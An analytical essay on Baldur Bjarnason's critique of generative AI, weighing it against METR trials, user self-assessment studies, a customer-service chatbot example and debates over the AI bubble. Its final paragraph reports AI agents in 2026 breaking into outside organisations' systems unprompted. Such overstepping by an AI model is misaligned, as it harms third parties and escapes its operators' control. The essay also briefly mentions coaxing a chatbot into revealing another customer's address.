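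Programmers seem able to tell roughly where AI helps them, though they are poor judges of how much. This weakens an objection that a follower of Bjarnason could make, that METR is relying on beliefs its first trial discredited. If programmers had no idea where AI helps, the tasks they held back should be no different from the rest. But *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. These estimates come from the same patchy data.

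METR (2026) found far larger claims in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, since AI makes it tempting to do quick but unimportant jobs, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project barely needs. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

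The same caution applies to any survey that asks people how many hours AI saves them. They have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, which is the comparison METR's programmers got wrong. If a group of scientists reported saving seven hours a week, they may well have saved time, especially with better tools than METR first tested, but we couldn't tell from the survey whether they saved seven hours or two.

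### Whether knowing about AI helps

Bjarnason says intelligence doesn't protect people from these errors. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether knowledge of AI does. In the study, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test and had to consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, at least once for each.

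ChatGPT improved the participants' scores. They got 13.0 problems right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI. But they believed they had got 16.5 right. They also guessed they would have got 11.6 right alone, so they credited ChatGPT with about 4.9 extra points when the measured gain was about 3.5.

People with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in how far people overestimated. The questionnaire also measured how critically people appraised AI and how well they could use it, but neither was significantly related to the size of the error.

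A second experiment makes it harder to blame the chatbot for users' overconfidence. Fernandes and colleagues offered a small bonus for accurate self-assessment and included a group working without AI. The ChatGPT users scored 13.3 and guessed they had scored 17.1, while the others scored 9.7 and guessed 13.6. Both groups overestimated themselves by nearly four points despite the bonus.

Knowing that people overestimate their gains from AI may be more useful than knowing about the technology. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group in its survey, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowledge of the earlier gap between believed and measured gains. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do different work.

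### Willison, Downes and the case for experience

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison criticised the essay in a Hacker News discussion that the website frontpage reproduces. He said that Bjarnason, an outspoken sceptic, first describes how easily clever people fool themselves and then argues against what he, Willison, considers clear evidence that language models help programmers. Willison suggested that Bjarnason reread the first half and ask whether he was fooling himself too.

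Willison is right that bias can work in both directions. Someone who expects a chatbot to fail will notice its failures and may give up before learning to use it well. But this gives neither man a reason to trust his own impressions. Willison agreed that the research was poor, and found most of the papers he had read "pretty disappointing". He hoped that Bjarnason would change his mind if good research went against him. In May 2026, three months after METR's update, Bjarnason wrote in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* (2026) that his views on the technology were roughly the same as when he first published the book. His objections include social harms, which tests of speed don't measure, but the tools had changed a great deal in those three years.

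Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education, accepts Bjarnason's premise that people have no real protection against being scammed, and recalls being talked into overpaying for a camera lens in the Canary Islands. But he objects, "But, but, but... we can't live our lives that way." Several people in the Hacker News discussion gave reasons for the same objection. One argued that programmers choose languages and tools without waiting for trials, and would never start a company if they had to wait. Another recommended a careful assessment followed by cautious use.

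Bjarnason could reply that other people's haste is not a good reason to hurry, and his essay does dismiss programmers' debates about languages as "largely anecdotal gossip". But waiting has drawbacks too, and trials are slow. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that productivity studies lag far behind AI development. By the time a trial of the current model has results, its successor will probably be out. Bjarnason's advice to hold off until the bubble pops is reasonable if the benefits are small or the harms large, but his argument about self-deception can't establish that either is true.

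### What a person can test alone

One participant in the discussion cited his own experience, saying he had "no idea of programming" but had used ChatGPT and a template to build a copy of Hacker News in a day. He has a fairly good idea of what he could have built without help, so the website is decent evidence that ChatGPT got him further. He also mentioned that registration did not work on the live version, a fault that any visitor could find. But someone who can't program can't tell whether the code would keep users' passwords safe.

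A person can therefore judge a chatbot without outside help when a mistake would be obvious and it is clear what would have happened without the tool. A spreadsheet formula with a known answer meets both conditions, and so does a working program made by someone who could not have written one without the chatbot.

How well users can judge AI's benefit also depends on its size. If METR's programmer was right that AI turned 20-hour jobs into two-hour ones, he didn't need a trial to notice. But a 20% change is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between tasks. The first METR trial averaged about 15 tasks per programmer, and even with all 246 tasks combined, the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. A programmer who tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI on each of 15 tasks would learn very little about an effect that small.

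Users can't notice some effects of generative AI, however closely they pay attention, because those effects appear later or fall on other people. Bjarnason expected generated code to make programs more expensive to maintain, and the person who pays for that maintenance may not be the one who saved time by generating the code. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT improved students' performance on mathematics practice problems by 48%, but those students did 17% worse in exams than a control group. A student judging only by the practice problems would have thought ChatGPT had helped.

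## What he advises firms and why he rejects AI hype

Bjarnason wrote *The Intelligence Illusion* for employees whose boss has asked them to look into ChatGPT, and much of his advice follows from his account of why people overestimate AI. In the finale he calls the illusion "the fatal flaw of all AI assistant and copilot systems", because people who treat a chatbot as an expert become more confident in work that has got worse. A firm depends on its staff to notice when they are unsure. An analyst who doubts her forecast will ask a colleague to check it, but she won't ask if a chatbot has removed her doubts without fixing the errors. In *Statistical illusion*, Hidde de Vries quotes a sharper warning from Bjarnason, who compares delegating decisions to a chatbot with "phoning a psychic for advice".

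### The recommendations

The first edition contained six recommendations. In the second, published in late 2024, Bjarnason dropped one and made most of the others stricter.

| First edition (2023) | Second edition |
|---|---|
| Be aware of the abundance of bullshit and snake oil | "AI" is an industry dominated by bullshit and snake oil |
| Only use specialised tools that you've vetted | Avoid large and general-purpose generative models |
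| Strengthen your defences against fraud and abuse | The same |
| Prefer internal tools over externally-facing chatbots | Do not give customers direct access to a generative model |
| Prefer transparent and open generative AI | Dropped |
| Use it primarily for derivation, conversion, and modification | If you have to, use generative models mostly to modify |

Bjarnason starts with distrust because he thinks technology companies have not been very credible in the past. Downes replied that this complaint fits corporate research, which gets most of the attention, but that real scientists do much of the work.

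Bjarnason argued against large general-purpose models partly because of their performance. He cited a comparison in which ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, did worse than smaller specialised models on most language tasks, but that doesn't show how the models of 2026 would compare. His other reasons have held up better. Companies train these models on more text than anyone can vet, and a firm that uses one might become "the legal test case" for how some regulation applies to AI. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) also objects that general-purpose chatbots give a single authoritative answer, hide how they reached it, and are displacing specialised systems. A tool with one job, such as sorting invoices, is also easier to test, because the firm can draw up a list of right answers.

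The advice on fraud applies even to firms that don't use AI. *Adversarial Communication* (Glyph, 2026) explains why language models are so useful to criminals. A spammer doesn't need accurate text, because the recipient does all the checking. If a model raises the response rate from 1% to 5%, 5,000 people respond to a mailing of 100,000 messages instead of 1,000.

Bjarnason prefers modification because the firm already has the original. An employee who asks a model to turn a report into slides can compare the two, but there is no original to check an invented report against. This protection is limited, though. A summary is also a modification, and in *My writing on AI; the story so far* (2023) he says that summarising features don't work properly. Someone also still has to make the comparison, and automation bias makes that less likely.

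Bjarnason no longer recommends smaller open-source models. In the *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media*, he says he once thought they might offer a way out of the bubble. He gave up on them because nobody can recreate the models from the published code and their licences often restrict commercial use.

He also divides managers into true believers, true sceptics and "sceptical believers" to make an argument about when to adopt AI. If AI is revolutionary, he argues, its early versions will soon be obsolete and fraud will be common, so a rational believer experiments with it but keeps it out of the core business. A rational sceptic avoids it too. The sceptical believer thinks it may have some value, adopts it in a few departments to limit the risk, and ends up depending on outdated tools without the expertise to notice. This is a good argument against rebuilding a business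 around a new product, but a much weaker one against uses that a firm could quickly abandon, such as drafting routine emails.

### A customer-service chatbot

Bjarnason warns in particular against "scuttling customer service with untested chatbots". Chatbots are hard to test. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 97% of questions correctly, and a manager tries it with 20 questions before the launch. The chance that she sees no mistakes is 0.97^20, or about 54%. She would need to ask roughly 100 questions to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

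At 10,000 questions a month, 300 customers then get a wrong answer. One of them asks how long he has to return a coat. The shop allows 30 days, but the chatbot generates a friendly reply that gives him 60. He can't spot the error because he doesn't know the policy and the reply is worded as confidently as a correct one. When he brings the coat back on day 45, the shop has to refund him or argue with him.

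The shop may be slow to find out. Glyph points out that businesses see customer support as a cost and try to resolve each case faster, so the case of the man with the coat would count as a success because it ended quickly. In his first edition, Bjarnason also warned that firms might add new security holes to their own products. For example, if the chatbot can look up orders, someone may find a wording that makes it display another customer's address.

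The chatbot could still be a good investment for some firms. If it saves €2 per question, it saves €20,000 a month, and the 300 errors would have to cost about €67 each to cancel that out. A clothes shop might accept that risk, but a pharmacy shouldn't. Bjarnason's flat rule therefore seems too broad, though a firm needs to know its error rate to make this calculation.

The answer also changes quickly with the error rate. If the chatbot got one answer in ten wrong, it would make 1,000 errors a month, and an average cost of €20 per error would wipe out the saving. Giving the chatbot the current returns policy should lower the rate, but the shop would still have to measure it.

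Bjarnason's milder advice in 2023 was to use chatbots only inside the firm, so that an employee reads each answer before a customer does. But by his own account of automation bias, the employee will check the answers less and less. His advice on using models to modify existing text suits a shop better. The shop could have a model rewrite its returns policy in plainer language once, have someone compare the result with the original, and then publish it.

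### What changed in his views

The subtitle changed from "a practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI" in the first edition to "Why generative models are bad for business" in the second. In *Praise for my ebooks*, Bjarnason quotes, with evident approval, a reader who found the first edition "neither pro- nor anti-AI", which would be an unlikely description of the second.

Bjarnason nevertheless says that he has hardened towards the industry but not towards the technology. He wrote this in *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, published on his own site on 9 February 2026. The May date is that of a copy, so the essay doesn't show how he responded to METR's second trial. In it, he compares his book to a report on the dangers of lead paint that mentions, for completeness, that the paint might make production slightly cheaper, after which most readers ask where they can get some.

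Bjarnason is right that his list of faults is old. *Code Generation*, a summary card based on the first edition of his book, already warned that coding assistants produce insecure and bloated code and never tell programmers that an idea is bad. The book's mild tone was partly an editor's work. In 2024, Bjarnason recalled that the editor kept catching passages that were too opinionated and asking for references.

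Bjarnason used to see more promise in generative AI, even if the faults he lists are the same. In *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion*, he called language models "amazing language engines" and quoted his afterword, where he said he had never seen such a gap between a technology's potential and his trust in its makers. He thought the potential in programming was obvious. By 2024 he ranked generative models among the worst ideas to come out of software in recent years, cryptocurrencies included, and in February 2026 he named speech recognition and transcription as the only usable tools.

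His opinion of transcription models improved. In the 2025 interview, he said he used OpenAI's Whisper to caption videos, and that fixing its worst transcripts took more work than typing them himself. A year later he wrote that transcription models save a lot of work as long as people avoid Whisper. He gives no measurements, so he seems to be trusting his own experience, which he tells others not to do. Captions are a fair exception, because anyone can check them against the recording.

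Bjarnason made a larger concession in "The old world of tech is dying and the new cannot be born", an essay in his *All Writing* feed dated 14 May 2026. He compares language models to leaded petrol, saying that they may benefit individual users with decades of expertise if nobody else uses them, but that the results are catastrophic when everybody does. This concedes part of what Willison had said about skilled programmers, and is hard to reconcile with the claim that only transcription is useful.

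Bjarnason's account of the companies' intentions is less consistent. In July 2023 he was sure that they had created the illusion by accident. In 2026 he wrote that the technology "obviously and seemingly deliberately" played on anthropomorphism. He said he had discovered this while researching the book, which came out before he called the illusion an accident. The two views are compatible if companies stumbled on the effect and kept it because users liked it. Training on human rankings could produce a flattering chatbot without anyone planning it, but giving the chatbot a human name is a deliberate choice. The 2026 essay contains no evidence of what any company intended.

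### Why programmers disagree

Bjarnason's low opinion of the software industry also informs his explanation of why programmers who see the same things in AI draw opposite conclusions. *The two worlds of programming* (Bjarnason, 2026), first published on 16 March, argues that both groups expect language models to multiply existing software practices with very little human attention. Programmers who think the industry has been thriving expect this to make the world richer, while those who think software has been in a worsening crisis since 2007 expect a disaster.

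He is one of the pessimists. In his view, companies with captive customers face no consequences for bad software. His example is the security firm CrowdStrike, which caused outages around the world, but whose shares were higher in March 2026 than at their peak before the outage. He therefore accepts that programmers who feel more productive "are right", but he thinks AI is speeding up "work that doesn't matter".

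Willison (2026) had posted a different explanation on his blog four days earlier. In that explanation, some programmers always loved the craft and others mainly wanted a finished product, but nobody could tell them apart while everyone wrote code by hand. Neither explanation includes survey data, and each could be true of different people.

The developer Avdi makes a point that bears more directly on a firm's decision. In *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, he objects to sceptics who conclude from "GenAI is an ugly business" or "some organizations are not structured to succeed with it" that it doesn't work. He calls AI a "personal force-multiplier", and METR's programmers got that kind of self-report wrong, but his distinction holds even if he has misjudged his own speed. The software writer Martin Fowler has published a similar observation, that one enthusiastic team can make almost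 anything work with AI agents because its members sit together and know what to check, while two hundred people cannot work that way. So an enthusiast and a sceptic may both be describing their own workplaces accurately.

Bjarnason ends by saying that neither group can change the other's mind, because the disagreement comes from their worldviews. That is too pessimistic for someone who asks for better research. Both groups can learn from a trial whether AI shortens a task and whether the resulting code breaks more often.

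### The bubble and the forecasts

Bjarnason attributes the rush to adopt AI mainly to a financial bubble. In February 2023 he argued that the technology industry had bungled every "disruption" it had promised for a decade, and that AI was its last chance to keep the boom going. He says in the interview that most of the money in technology comes from swings in share prices and cryptocurrencies, so many companies need only a plausible story about their products. In *The print edition of The Intelligence Illusion is available for order* (2025), he admits that the bubble grew bigger and more irrational than he had expected. In the May 2026 essay he adds that it depends on American political power, which he believes is collapsing.

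Horan (2026), in *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, writes that seven companies closely tied to generative AI gained $16 trillion in value over three years and now make up a third of the value of all listed US companies. Even if this is a bubble, that would not show that the product is useless. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that open models are only months behind the best ones, which limits what the leading companies can charge. AI could transform the economy while investors in the leading companies lose money. A firm that waits for the crash, as Bjarnason advises, would learn little from it about whether the tools work.

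In March 2023, Bjarnason warned companies claiming double-digit productivity improvements that everyone else would soon see through their claims. At the end of that year, he called the idea that language models create more value than they destroy "a completely unproven hypothesis", and in 2025 he said they did not measurably change productivity.

National statistics are an imprecise way to check this, because an average can hide gains in a small share of work. If AI cut the time needed for a tenth of all work by 20%, the country would need 2% fewer hours for the same output. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is easy to miss.

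The gains should be easier to see in programming. In *Programming in 2026*, Montalenti describes programmers who release whole working codebases having written almost none of the code themselves.

Bjarnason could fairly reply that the amount of code is a poor measure, since he had warned of bloat. METR's second trial measured working time instead, and its results suggested a saving but did not rule out a slowdown. His claim that the models make no measurable difference therefore looks weaker than it did in 2025, but the trial did not refute it.

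The spread of AI through business is weaker evidence that it is useful than any measurement of working time, because firms can adopt something useless, and Bjarnason thinks many do so out of fear of missing out. In the first edition he told them that being first in software is rarely an advantage, which would mean a firm loses little by waiting. That applies better to firms that sell software than to firms that only use it, because if a tool does save time, a firm loses that saving for as long as it waits, whatever its competitors do.

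### AGI and criti-hype

Bjarnason sees talk of AGI as part of the sales pitch. A company that claims to be building a new form of life can present today's faulty product as an early stage of something enormous. He compares belief in AGI to belief in aliens, and thinks no amount of research will change the minds of people who want to believe in it. That comparison is too convenient for him, since it gives him a reason to discount anyone who offers evidence.

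Bjarnason extends the charge to people who fear AI. "Criti-hype", a term he takes from other critics, is criticism of a technology that accepts its makers' claims about its power. He compares the industry's warnings to a carmaker promoting a car as so powerful that it might not be safe. He says many doomsday critics take such marketing at face value and "extrapolate science-fiction disasters" from it. In *The polarisation of AI discourse serves nobody except power* (2023), he sides with those who think the danger comes from AI that doesn't work properly, a group he says "AGI doomers and evangelists alike" have shut out.

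Some of his fellow critics think this focuses on the wrong problem. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer call it "dangerously inadequate" to treat AI as a scam or warnings of doom as advertising when, in their view, people are losing jobs and visas because of AI. Calling a warning criti-hype also doesn't show that it is false. A carmaker may boast that its car is dangerously fast to sell more cars, but the boast may still be true, and testing the car is the way to find out.

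In 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems without being told to. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (METR, August 2026) examines one such case. Breaking into these systems takes skill, so people who worry about capable AI are no longer extrapolating only from advertisements. The break-ins fell far short of the catastrophes that doomsday critics predict, and they are not evidence that an agent would seek power for its own sake. They also fit part of Bjarnason's view, because the harm came from agents failing to work as their makers intended and did not require AGI.
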